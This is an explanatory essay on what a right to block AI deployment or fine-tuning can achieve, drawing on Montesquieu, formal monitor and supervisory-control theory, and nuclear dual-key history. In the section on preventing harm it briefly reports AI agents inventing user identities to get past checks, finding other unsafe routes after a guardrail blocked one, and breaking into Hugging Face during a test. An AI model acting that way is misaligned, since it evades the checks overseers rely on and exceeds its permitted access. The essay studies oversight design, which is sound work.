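# Veto-only control over AI: what a right to block deployments and fine-tuning can and cannot achieve

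## What is a veto-only right over an AI system?

A veto-only right over an AI system is a right to block actions involving that system, but not to require an action or choose a replacement for a blocked one. The party with this right is the veto holder, and the party that chooses which actions to put forward is the proposer. A government that can halt the release of a model holds a veto-only right against the company that built it, and a board committee that can delay a launch holds one against the company's managers. A developer holds one against its customers if its terms forbid certain uses. For example, it can forbid a bank to score loan applicants with its model, but it can't make the bank use the model for anything.

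A positive right lets its holder require that something happen, such as a release, a repair, or service to a particular customer. People discussing who "controls" frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) often fail to distinguish positive rights from veto-only rights.

### Rejecting and resolving

Montesquieu distinguished the power of resolving from the power of rejecting in his chapter on the English constitution, in Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He defined the power of resolving as the right to ordain something by one's own authority or to amend what others have ordained, and the power of rejecting as the right to annul a resolution that someone else has taken.

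Amending a plan counts as resolving, not just rejecting. A regulator that can change a release plan from "everyone" to "hospitals only" and make the new plan binding therefore has a positive right, whereas a veto only lets it refuse the plan. Conditional approval falls between the two, because the regulator agrees not to block the plan if the developer makes stated changes. This gives the regulator influence, but the developer can still drop the whole project. On Montesquieu's account, approval from someone who can only reject adds nothing, since it is just "a declaration that he intends to make no use of his privilege". A veto holder who signs a launch plan therefore doesn't oblige anyone to launch.

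Montesquieu gave the power of rejecting to parties he trusted to defend themselves but not to direct others. He thought hereditary nobles might serve their own interests, so they should only be able to reject tax laws, where others had most to gain by corrupting them. A monarch needed a veto to protect his office, but liberty would end if he could also decide what the laws said. Since each party could stop the others, Montesquieu expected the natural result to be "repose or inaction". His only answer was that human affairs have to move, which would force the powers to move together. That may hold for a state that must raise taxes every year, but nothing comparable forces a developer and a regulator to agree on a release.

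The standard example of preventive power was the Roman tribunes, who protected the common people and could halt the acts of other magistrates. In *The Tribunate*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau wrote of such a body that "while it can do nothing, it can prevent anything from being done". He thought this made it stronger, since people revere a defender of the laws more than the prince who executes them. But he warned that a tribunate becomes a tyranny once it seizes the executive power it exists to restrain. By his account, Rome's tribunes gradually enlarged their power until it served the emperors who destroyed the republic.

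### Consultation, inspection and ownership

A right to be consulted is weaker than a veto: the proposer has to listen, and may then go ahead. A right to inspect is also weaker, however deep the inspection goes. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that independent evaluators of frontier models can look and warn but cannot stop anything. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent access at the level of an employee, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Those are rights to inspect. (Montesquieu wanted exactly this for legislatures, which in his scheme may examine how the executive carries out the laws but may not halt it.)

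A right to stop something is easily confused with a right to inspect it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "institutional veto", a formal authority to halt the transfer or deployment of AI research when a credible risk of weaponisation appears. It cites the inspection authority of the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, but an inspector who finds a hidden reactor needs someone else to shut it down. The proposal also goes beyond a veto, because it would have veto bodies steer resources towards peaceful research, which requires a positive right.

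Ownership is much stronger than a veto. Within the law, the owner of a model may run, alter, license, sell or delete it, and may refuse to let others do any of these things. A veto holder has only part of that power to refuse.

### What there is to block

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and change it. Deployment means making a model available for use, inside or outside the developer's organization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines fine-tuning as adapting a model after its initial training by training it on additional data. Fine-tuning can make a model better at medical coding, for example, but it can also remove a safeguard.

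A developer can let others use a model in two ways. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains the difference by pointing out that a model is both information and a tool. The developer can publish the weights as a file, or it can keep the file on servers it controls and let customers send requests over the internet. On its own servers, the developer can check who is asking, refuse some requests, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. It can do none of this with copies of a published file.

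Publishing only part of the file does not help much either. Shevlane describes Microsoft researchers who worried about a chatbot's offensive output and released the chatbot without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could generate no text unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them full use of the chatbot.

### One model, three options

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The developer can release the model to everyone, offer it only to vetted defenders (the organisations that maintain and protect the software), or withhold it. The choice is hard because attackers need to find the same flaws. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, Anthropic said the same general improvements made its own model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them.

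That model is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic chose in April 2026 to offer only to defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large firms as launch partners and says over 40 more organisations have access. Fortune (2026) reported that the company did not plan a general release. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI made a similar choice in November, releasing GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers.

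A veto holder whose right covers the release decision as a whole can block either general release or defenders-only access, and in both cases the model is withheld. It cannot replace general release with defenders-only access, because only the developer can decide to offer the model to defenders. It also cannot add an organization to the list of defenders. The launch partners for Mythos Preview all had their headquarters in the United States. If a veto holder had wanted a Kenyan hospital network to have the model too, it could only have threatened to block access for everyone else.

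### The choices in a veto's design

Two vetoes over the same model can differ enormously in effect. Whoever designs one has to settle at least five things.

- Its scope, meaning the set of actions that it reaches: training, release, a customer's use, fine-tuning. Sahoo and colleagues would let their veto reach transfer and deployment but leave inquiry and publication alone. Montesquieu's complaint about the tribunes was one of scope, since they could halt the executive as well as legislation, which in his view did "infinite mischief". Fineness matters as much as breadth. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) mentions reports that some leading developers have accepted government approval rights over individual customers for their most advanced systems. A veto that works customer by customer *can* whittle a general release down to vetted defenders, so long as the developer is still willing to serve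 those who remain.
- Whether it acts before or after the event. The United States acquired both forms in June 2026, by the account in *Sovereign by necessity?*: an executive order set up a standing review of frontier models before release, and a directive applied export controls to a model that was already running. A veto after the event works on a service, because the developer can switch a service off. It comes too late for published weights. Rosenbacke and colleagues state the general rule, that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can stop or constrain it beforehand.
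- What silence means. If silence means yes, a veto holder that is overworked or short of information lets things through. If silence means no, it can block a release without ever giving a reason. A rocket launch avoids the problem by polling every station in turn, with a single "no-go" enough to hold the countdown. Stock exchanges avoid it differently: they fix in advance the price movement at which trading stops, so that nobody has to decide in a panic.
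- Who can override it, and how. Sahoo and colleagues pair their veto with an appeal procedure. The Roman senate had a cruder device, which Rousseau describes: it let the number of tribunes grow so that it could use one to check another. His own preference was to suspend the whole office for periods fixed by law.
- What happens if the veto holder blocks. This is the default outcome, and it includes whatever rivals and attackers do next.

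Designers seem to neglect the default outcome most. Sahoo and colleagues present a formula in which ethical knowledge, an identified risk and a protected veto together imply that militarisation does not occur. That follows only if the veto binds everyone who could carry out the militarisation. Their toy model doesn't test this, because it sets restraint under a veto equal to the level the veto enforces.

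By contrast, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) specifies a default for when approvers deadlock. It discusses AI chips that would run under an agreed set of rules, in a scheme where any one approver could in effect veto the operations of the whole industry. During a deadlock, a baseline ruleset would still permit any computation at a sufficiently small scale, so frontier research would stop but ordinary users would not be affected. The proposal concedes that major states would probably not accept an indefinite halt to their frontier research, and the default is of little use if they refuse to abide by it.

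### Harm by action and harm by omission

Harm here means a loss that someone suffers, whether it results from action or inaction. Suppose a developer releases the flaw-finding model to everyone, an attacker uses it to find a hole in a hospital's software, and the hospital loses its patients' records. A veto over release can prevent this loss. But the hospital could lose the same records if the developer withholds the model, because the software's maintainers might never find the hole and an attacker might find it by older methods. The veto holder can't prevent that loss if the developer prefers to withhold the model, since a veto holder can only block a release or allow it. In computer science, a requirement that something never happens, such as misuse, is called a safety property, and a requirement that something eventually happens, such as flaws getting fixed, is called a liveness property.

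Withholding an AI system could prevent considerable protective work. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that one automated run validated 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, each of which could let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, and generated patches for them at a cost of $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 a flaw. These are OpenAI's own figures.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude from access. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm per month, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers were already exploiting when they were disclosed fell by about 70 per cent.

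The share fell because the total grew while the number of exploited flaws stayed the same, so that last figure does not show that attacks were prevented. Anthropic also picked the firms, and Mosk could not see whether users installed the patches. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that withholding the model would have left more flaws in place, but weaker evidence that it would have let more attacks succeed.

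### When blocking means continuing

Whether a right is veto-only depends on the baseline, meaning what counts as doing nothing, and the baseline can be unclear. Suppose the flaw-finding model has been serving defenders for six months and the developer proposes to switch it off. A party that can veto the switch-off can, on paper, only say no, but in practice it can make the developer keep the service running. A veto over stopping something is therefore, in effect, a positive right. The same issue arises outside AI with the United States government's "golden share" in the steelmaker US Steel, which lets the government block plant closures.

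The baseline also affects how harm is classified. Defenders go without the model because of an omission if the developer never offers it, but because of an action if a government orders the service shut off after six months. From that day on, their position is the same either way, except for the flaws they fixed while they had the model.

A workable test of whether a right is veto-only is whether the proposer could comply with a block by doing nothing. A developer can comply with a block on releasing a model by leaving the model alone. But if it is told not to end a service, it has to keep paying for chips, electricity and staff, so the right behind that instruction is not veto-only, whatever its legal form. The test is imperfect because even an unreleased model needs guarding. If the developer did nothing, a thief could take the weights, and a veto over release doesn't let its holder make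 the developer pay for better security.

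## What can a party that can only block guarantee?

A veto holder can at best guarantee that certain events never happen. It can't guarantee that anything will happen, because the proposer can always comply by stopping. Computer scientists proved this for programs that supervise other programs, and they also found cases in which blocking fails to prevent an event.

### Safety and liveness properties

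The computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties from liveness properties in 1977, in work on proving programs correct. Alpern and Schneider supplied the formal definitions that later researchers adopted in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They model one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property $P$ as the set of runs that meet some requirement.

$P$ is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at an identifiable point, after which nothing can repair the breach:

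$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

Here $\sigma$ is a run, $\sigma_i$ is its first $i$ states, and $\beta$ is any way of continuing from there. "Nobody outside the developer ever copies the weights" is a safety property, since no later event can undo the first copy.

$P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning $\alpha$ still has some continuation that meets the requirement:

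$$\forall \alpha\; \exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

"Someone eventually fixes this flaw" is a liveness property. After ten years without a fix, one could still come tomorrow, so an observer can never conclude that the requirement has failed.

"Safety" is a technical term here. Serving customers in the order they arrive is a safety property, even if serving them out of order would harm nobody. Getting a hospital's software repaired is a liveness property, however many patients depend on it.

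Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the aim might be that nobody gets a flaw-finding model before an outside audit and that defenders eventually get it. The first part is a safety property and the second is a liveness property.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

Schneider later studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls work roughly like this. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

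His argument starts from the fact that the monitor observes only a single run, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, not on other runs that might have occurred. This excludes some familiar requirements. For instance, whether a bank's model discriminates against a loan applicant may depend on what it would have decided about a similar applicant from another group, and a monitor that observes one decision at a time can't check that.

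The monitor also has to decide using only the steps taken so far. If those steps break the rule, it must stop the run immediately, even if later steps would have put things right, because the program might end before it reaches them. So no acceptable run may have an unacceptable beginning. Finally, a monitor that rejects a run has to do so after a finite number of steps. The rule must therefore be a safety property, which means that every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable at a definite point and no later steps can make it acceptable.

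Schneider's example is an online seller. A monitor can enforce the rule that once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except deliver. But the seller can take the money and stop, so a monitor that can only halt the seller cannot enforce the stronger rule that payment guarantees delivery. Similarly, if a regulator barred a developer from all other uses of a model until it had served hospitals, the developer could comply without serving hospitals by closing the project.

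Setting a deadline for a fix doesn't let a party that can only block guarantee that the fix happens. "Someone fixes the flaw within 90 days" is a safety property, because failure would occur at an identifiable point, the end of the ninetieth day. But Schneider observed that a monitor can't enforce a deadline measured in seconds, because it can't stop time. It can enforce a deadline measured in the program's own steps, by halting the program before it takes one too many. So although every property that halting can enforce is a safety property, halting can't enforce every safety property.

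*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this precise by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. Suppose every request must lead to a delivery within three ticks. Three ticks after a request, the delivery may still come in time, so the monitor has no ground to intervene. If the fourth tick comes before the delivery, the rule is broken, and the monitor can't prevent that tick. It could refuse the request at the outset, but then it would also refuse requests that the system would have met on time.

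Basin and colleagues contrast this with a rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can enforce the rule by blocking logins. Similarly, a regulator could block all of a developer's releases for a month after a security incident. Deadlines for desired events are still useful because they establish when someone failed in a duty. A court can then award damages, which a veto holder has no power to do.

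A less strict monitor would notify the program of a refused step and let it try a different one. Schneider found that allowing this would not enlarge the set of enforceable rules. Conditional approval therefore has the same formal limit as outright refusal, although it may well lead to better proposals in practice.

### Monitors that can also insert actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studied a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress a single action without ending the program and can insert actions on the program's behalf. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), by the same three researchers, compared edit automata with monitors that can only halt the program.

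Under a tighter version of Schneider's result, a halting monitor enforces exactly those safety properties that meet two conditions. A computer must be able to decide whether a given finite run complies, and the empty run, in which the program does nothing, must comply. If doing nothing breaks the rule, the monitor cannot prevent a violation by halting the program.

Edit automata can enforce all of these properties and some liveness properties. For example, they can enforce the rule that a program must eventually perform an audit if it does anything. A halting monitor can't enforce this rule, because a program that hasn't yet performed the audit might still do so. An edit automaton withholds the program's actions while the program continues as if they had taken effect, then releases them all once the program performs the audit. If the program never performs it, none of its actions take effect,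 which satisfies the rule because a program that does nothing needs no audit.

So this stronger monitor ensures that nothing else takes effect without an audit, but it still doesn't make the audit happen. A veto holder can similarly refuse every release until the developer has completed an audit. Enforcing this order is probably the most useful thing a veto can do for a good outcome, but it can't ensure that the developer ever does the audit.

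Ligatti and colleagues point out limits to the technique of holding actions back. A monitor can't hold back an email and report it as sent if the program needs the reply before it can continue. It also can't insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't hold. Similarly, a regulator couldn't repair a model itself if only the developer had the weights.

Edit automata cannot enforce some liveness properties. For example, if a program can have several files open at once, no edit automaton can enforce the rule that the program must eventually close every file it opens, because the program may always open another file before it closes the last. Software is in a somewhat similar position when researchers find new flaws before anyone has fixed the old ones.

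### Supervisors that disable events

Engineers found similar limits in their work on controlling factories and communication networks. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) surveys a theory in which a supervisor oversees a "plant" that generates events one after another. The supervisor can disable some events, called controllable, but not uncontrollable ones, such as the breakdown of a machine or the loss of a message. After each event, the supervisor decides which controllable events to permit next. The plant then determines which of the permitted events occurs, if any, and the supervisor can't force one.

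Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze, where the supervisor can shut every door except one. It keeps the two from meeting and keeps a way open for both to return to their starting rooms, though neither animal has to take it.

Their central result says which sets of histories a supervisor can confine the plant to. Let $L$ be the set of all histories that the plant could produce without supervision, $K$ the set that the supervisor wants to permit, and $\Sigma_u$ the set of uncontrollable events. $\overline{K}$ is $K$ together with every beginning of a history in $K$. Then $K$ is controllable if

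$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq \overline{K}$$

$K$ is controllable if any uncontrollable event that could follow a permitted history leads to another permitted history. If $K$ is not empty and includes all the beginnings of its own histories, a supervisor can confine the plant to exactly $K$ if and only if $K$ is controllable. If it isn't, there is still a largest controllable set inside $K$, which gives the plant as much freedom as the rule allows, but that set can be empty.

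A developer proposing releases to a regulator closely matches the plant in supervisory control theory, which generates events until someone prevents them. Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, report a complaint from other engineers, which may be right, that most real machines don't behave this way because they respond to commands.

### Train, release, fine-tune, leak, patch

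A simplified world has five events. A developer may *train* the flaw-finding model. Once the model exists, the developer may *release* it to defenders or *fine-tune* it, and a thief may *leak* it by copying the weights. After a release, defenders may *patch* a flaw in a hospital's software. A veto holder can disable every event except *leak*, because a thief can act without permission.

Suppose the veto holder wants to rule out leaks, so that $K$ contains every history without one. The history "train" is in $K$. A leak can follow it, and "train, leak" is not in $K$, so the controllability condition fails. Blocking release or fine-tuning doesn't help, because the thief needs only a trained model. The largest controllable set inside $K$ contains only the history in which nothing happens, so the veto holder has to block training itself to rule out a leak.

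Which event the supervisor must block depends on when a leak becomes possible. If thieves could reach the weights only through customers' machines, a leak could happen only after release, so the supervisor could permit training and fine-tuning but block release. In general, it has to block the last event it controls before a leak becomes possible, which may be long before anyone attempts a theft.

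A rule about order is easier to enforce. Suppose the developer can fine-tune the model to refuse requests for working attacks, and the veto holder wants no release before that. The veto holder disables *release* until *fine-tune* has occurred, and the rule holds in every history. This includes the history where a thief leaks the model before fine-tuning and attackers get the unmodified version, because the rule covers only release, not leaks.

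Now suppose the aim is that defenders patch the hospital's flaw. The veto holder can leave *patch* enabled forever, but the defenders may never do it. Disabling every other action would force them to patch only if some action had to happen next, and none has to, since the developer might not even train the model.

Ramadge and Wonham have a weaker guarantee called nonblocking, which means that from every permitted history, some permitted continuation completes the task. If the task is to patch the flaw, a patch always remains possible. In the five-event world, no supervisor can provide even this guarantee while ruling out leaks, because every path to a patch begins with training, and training makes a leak possible.

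Adding a second veto holder can make things worse. Ramadge and Wonham note that two supervisors that each leave a task possible may together make it impossible. For example, one regulator might refuse release until the developer has fine-tuned the model, while another refuses fine-tuning until it has seen how the released version behaves. Under either regulator alone, defenders could still get the model and patch the flaw. Under both, the developer can neither release nor fine-tune the model.

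A supervisor can guarantee more if it can force events as well as block them. Reniers and Cai extend the theory with "forcible" events, which a supervisor can make happen ahead of others. In one of their examples, a controller can make a plane land soon but can't keep it in the air forever, which is roughly the reverse of a veto. Their condition allows a dangerous uncontrollable event to be possible, provided that the supervisor can force some acceptable event first. Suppose the supervisor also has a positive right to force a sixth event, *lock*, which makes the weights impossible to copy. It can then permit training and force *lock* straight afterwards, and the developer can go on to release the model. This assumes that the lock takes effect before anyone steals the weights. If the supervisor also has a positive right to force *patch*, it can make the repair happen after a release.

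### Four conditions for preventing a harm

These results imply that a veto can prevent a given harm only if every route to the harm passes the veto point, the holder can recognise the harm from what it sees, the block comes in time, and the default outcome does not include the same harm.

In the five-event world, the leak bypassed a veto over release, which shows why routes matter. Schneider raises the same issue for a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the rule works only if its author has identified them all. AI agents make this harder because they look for other ways to finish a task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes models that invented user identities to get past checks and found other unsafe paths after a guardrail blocked the direct one. A veto over release also cannot prevent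 harm that a system causes before release. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Violations of some rules are easy to recognise, while violations of others are very hard to recognise. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that fixed rules in ordinary software could enforce 74 per cent of the security and safety requirements in three benchmarks for AI agents. One such rule would stop an agent from cancelling a flight that has already flown. Other requirements need judgement. For example, *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) says that only a fallible judge can decide whether a message contains personal information. A veto holder over frontier models has to answer questions that seem far harder, such as whether a new model will help attackers more than defenders.

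When a block must come depends on whether the harm is reversible. A monitor that halts an agent acts just before a step, and by then the decisive step may already have happened. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that runtime monitors guarantee only the next step or a short stretch ahead, so they can miss harm that builds up gradually through steps that each look harmless.

The earlier a veto holder blocks, the less it knows about what it is blocking. In the five-event world, the last chance to prevent a leak comes before training, when nobody has seen what the model can do. If the veto holder waits for tests of the finished model, it will know more when it decides on release, but it can no longer be sure of preventing a leak.

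The condition on the default outcome matches Ligatti and colleagues' requirement that the empty run, in which the program takes no actions, must comply. In their theory a halted program produces no further actions, so the result of halting is known in advance. A government that halts one developer cannot be sure of the result, because rivals and attackers carry on. A fallback mode agreed in advance can make the default outcome less harmful, but only if somebody runs it.

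Engineers who build guardrails for AI agents use a similar checklist. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) recommends blocking an agent's actions at runtime only if the event is visible beforehand, the rule is clear enough to apply, the interruption is tolerable and a later review would come too late. These heuristics overlap with the conditions on recognition and timing, but requiring a tolerable interruption is weaker than requiring that the harm won't happen anyway. The weaker requirement is understandable for an agent that books flights, because refusing a booking usually leaves things as they were. It is much less safe to assume that blocking a frontier model with several competitors would do the same.

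### From programs to institutions

The negative results carry over to institutions better than the positive ones. Schneider's monitor applies its rule every time, and it still can't make a good event happen. A ministry that can only block can't either, because the other party may do nothing. The four conditions concern what a veto holder is able to prevent, but a ministry might be able to block a harm and choose not to.

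The positive results rest on assumptions that institutions rarely meet. The theory assumes that the program can't corrupt the monitor or get around it, but a developer can lobby a regulator, sue it, or move the work to another country. A developer can also change its plans because it expects a veto. None of the theorems covers this, because the plant in Ramadge and Wonham's theory has a fixed set of possible histories and no preferences among them.

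Ramadge and Wonham's condition applies to risk only by analogy. It does not account for probability, so a supervisor that had to rule out leaks would block training over a one-in-a-million chance of theft. A government could reasonably accept that chance in return for thousands of repaired flaws, but its goal would then be to make a leak unlikely rather than to guarantee that none occurs. *What Can Be Enforced?* makes the same distinction for AI agents, between strict enforcement of a rule and a bound on risk that holds only under stated statistical assumptions.

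Institutions can also do better than the theorems imply, because people bargain. A developer that badly wants to release a model will probably agree to an audit first, but the veto holder has this influence only while it can refuse something the developer wants.

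## What happened when states held vetoes over one another's nuclear technology?

Britain and the United States gave each other a veto over the atomic bomb in 1943, and governments later made similar arrangements for missiles and reactor fuel. These vetoes worked best when the state with the veto kept physical control of something the other side needed, such as a key or a code.

### Britain's consent to the use of the bomb

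Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. It merged Britain's bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, with the much larger American one, because building duplicate plants would have wasted wartime resources. In Atomic Archive's text of the *Quebec Agreement*, the two countries agreed never to use the bomb against each other, not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent", and to share information about it with others only by mutual consent. A fourth clause let the American president limit Britain's commercial use of atomic energy after the war, since the United States carried most of the cost of production.

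The consent rule was the same for both countries, but only the United States was about to have a bomb, so in practice the rule gave Britain a veto over American use.

Britain gave its consent on 4 July 1945, at a Pentagon meeting of the Combined Policy Committee, the joint body that oversaw the project. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, Field Marshal Wilson said that his government agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan, and that Churchill might want to discuss it with President Truman at their coming Berlin conference. The committee took note. The entry does not specify a target, date or number of bombs, and the first test was still twelve days away. Britain had approved every use against Japan in advance, so it had no further decision to make before Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The Japan Times' *Britain backed use of A-bomb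 against Japan* (2013) described Britain's part as still not widely known in Japan.

Nothing suggests that Churchill wanted to refuse. If he had, he could have withdrawn British scientists or broken off cooperation over uranium, but he couldn't have physically stopped an American aircraft from dropping an American bomb. He wrote in his war memoirs that after the July consent the final decision lay mainly with Truman, who had the weapon.

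The agreement's veto over sharing information had more effect, and it worked against Britain. In 1944 American officials learned of a secret British deal with the physicist Hans von Halban, which let Britain use French reactor patents without paying in return for a promise to give France nuclear information after the war. The United States and Canada objected that this violated the Quebec Agreement, and Britain broke its promise. It probably gave way because it wanted to stay in the joint project, which the Americans dominated.

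### How Britain lost the right

Few people knew that Britain had a veto, and Congress did not know. In November 1945 Truman and Clement Attlee, the new British prime minister, agreed to replace the requirement for consent with one for prior consultation. The two governments never completed the revised agreement, so the 1943 clause formally stayed in force.

Congress then passed the McMahon Act of 1946, which ended technical cooperation with every ally. British scientists lost access to papers they had written days earlier. Britain could still refuse consent to a bombing, but this veto gave it no way to make the Americans share what the joint project had learned. It also could not enforce the cooperation that the Quebec Agreement had promised. In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb, which it first tested in 1952.

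Congress's atomic energy committee learned of the veto in May 1947, and its members were furious. Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense* records a meeting at which Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper raised it in connection with Marshall Plan aid to Europe. They understood that the United States had bound itself not to use the bomb without the consent of Britain and Canada, although Canada had never signed. Under Secretary of State Lovett attributed the clause partly to Britain's fear of the consequences it would face if the United States used the bomb in a European war.

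Britain needed the aid and also wanted nuclear information. On 7 January 1948 the two countries and Canada replaced the Quebec Agreement with a looser arrangement, the modus vivendi, which allowed limited sharing of information. The change ended Britain's veto over the bomb and the United States' right to restrict Britain's civil nuclear industry. Churchill asked Truman in 1951 for permission to publish the old agreement, but Truman declined. Churchill read it out in the House of Commons in 1954.

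As far as the record shows, Britain's consent right never prevented a use of the bomb, though it once obliged the Americans to get Britain's agreement. It also didn't secure Britain a continuing share in the technology, which mattered far more to British governments after the war.

### Two keys to one missile

Britain later regained a narrower veto. American bombers had returned to British bases, and the two governments agreed that using those bases in an emergency would be a joint decision. The veto covered only American weapons launched from those bases.

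The same principle applied to Thor, an American missile whose range of about 1,500 nautical miles was too short to reach the Soviet Union from the United States. The Americans needed to base it abroad and proposed to run the British sites with their own servicemen, but Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom* notes that this was politically awkward for the British government. The two governments agreed that Royal Air Force (RAF) crews would operate the missiles while the Americans kept control of the warheads, as the McMahon Act required. Kirtland Air Force Base's *This Week in History US and UK declared Thor IRBMs operational* says the final deployment was 60 missiles across 20 RAF squadrons, with American personnel maintaining the warheads.

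The Americans could have kept control by storing all the warheads at one base, RAF Lakenheath in Suffolk. But crews would then have needed up to 57 hours to make the missiles operational, and a Soviet attack could have destroyed them in that time. The two air forces instead chose a dual-key system, which let them keep the warheads with the missiles and cut the launch time to about 15 minutes.

BCAR's *Thor Missile* describes the physical steps of a launch. The missile lay on its side under a shelter. The crew:

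1. rolled back the shelter;
2. raised the missile with a hydraulic launcher;
3. fuelled it;
4. fired it.

An RAF officer's key started the missile, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Without the American key, the RAF could at most have launched a missile with an unarmed warhead. Either officer could therefore prevent a nuclear strike, but neither could carry one out alone.

The same was true of their governments. Under the agreement of February 1958, a launch required a joint decision by the two governments in the light of the circumstances at the time. Later that year, officials met in Washington to work out how they would reach that decision after a Soviet attack. These procedures could speed up a decision, but they did not commit either government to agree to a launch. The president might have refused even if Britain was under attack, and the prime minister might have refused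 a launch that the president wanted.

By default, the missiles would not be launched. Both governments wanted that on an ordinary day, but Britain might have faced disaster if Soviet leaders had believed that an American president would refuse to retaliate on its behalf. Britain therefore kept its own bombers and nuclear weapons alongside Thor, which it regarded as a step towards an independent deterrent.

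During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, crews brought 59 of the 60 missiles to operational readiness. Neither government ordered a launch, so the crisis did not test whether an officer would withhold his key if his ally demanded that he turn it. The alert was still dangerous despite the keys, because missiles that stand above ground and take 15 minutes to launch are easy targets, which gives their owners a reason to fire early.

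The dual-key arrangement ended without a dispute over its use. The United States had agreed to supply Thor missiles, spare parts and training for five years. By the end of that period, it had longer-range missiles that didn't need British bases. The RAF had deactivated the last Thors by September 1963. Britain's veto over their launch gave it no right to make the Americans keep supporting them.

### Locks that work at a distance

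The Thor system needed an American officer with a key at every site. Elsewhere in Europe, American control of weapons assigned to allies could be much weaker. In 1960 members of Congress's atomic energy committee toured NATO bases and found allied aircraft on alert with American bombs already loaded, and little more than a lone American sentry to stop an allied pilot from taking off without authorisation.

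In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links installed on American nuclear weapons in Europe. These are coded locks built into the weapons, and a crew cannot arm a weapon without the code. Early versions used short combinations, while later ones used longer codes and could disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. The United States could now leave a bomb with an ally and keep the code, so its veto no longer depended on a sentry. Designers of multi-party locks for AI chips hope to do something similar with computing power.

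The lock would delay a government that seized a bomb, but that government could probably dismantle the bomb eventually and recover the plutonium or uranium. The lock also can't make an ally carry out an attack once the code arrives.

Coded locks serve a different purpose from the two-person rule that governs American launch crews. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers must check a launch order against codes kept in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one lock. They must then turn two keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach. The rule protects against a single rogue officer, but it doesn't give another country a veto, because both officers serve the same government.

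All these controls make it harder to use a weapon when someone has properly ordered its use. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma: a weapon should always work when the legitimate authority orders it and never work otherwise. A simple calculation shows the conflict. Suppose a launch needs the consent of $n$ parties, each of whom approves a proper order with probability $a$ and an improper one with probability $w$. If they decide independently, the chances of a launch are

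$$P(\text{launch} \mid \text{proper}) = a^n, \qquad P(\text{launch} \mid \text{improper}) = w^n$$

With the invented values $a = 0.95$ and $w = 0.01$, adding a second party cuts the chance that an improper order succeeds from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the chance that a proper order succeeds from 95 to about 90 per cent. With four parties, a proper order succeeds only about 81 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that the parties' decisions are independent, which may overstate the protection against improper orders, because a false radar warning could mislead every party at once.

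The American armed services worried that locks could prevent an authorized launch. The navy did not want coded locks on its submarine missiles, since a submarine might survive an attack that killed everyone able to send it the code. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the air force had set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that the code would not delay a launch. The air force has denied ever using such a code. If Blair was right, the people the lock was meant to restrain had effectively disabled it without removing it.

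### Consent rights over reactor fuel

The United States also holds vetoes over civil nuclear programmes that use its exports. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act sets the terms on which it may supply reactors and fuel to another country, and Congress tightened those terms in 1978. The partner has to agree that, without American approval, it will not:

- transfer the material to a third country;
- enrich it, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction;
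- reprocess it, which means chemically separating the plutonium from spent fuel;
- alter plutonium, highly enriched uranium or spent fuel "in form or content", for example by turning a plutonium compound into metal.

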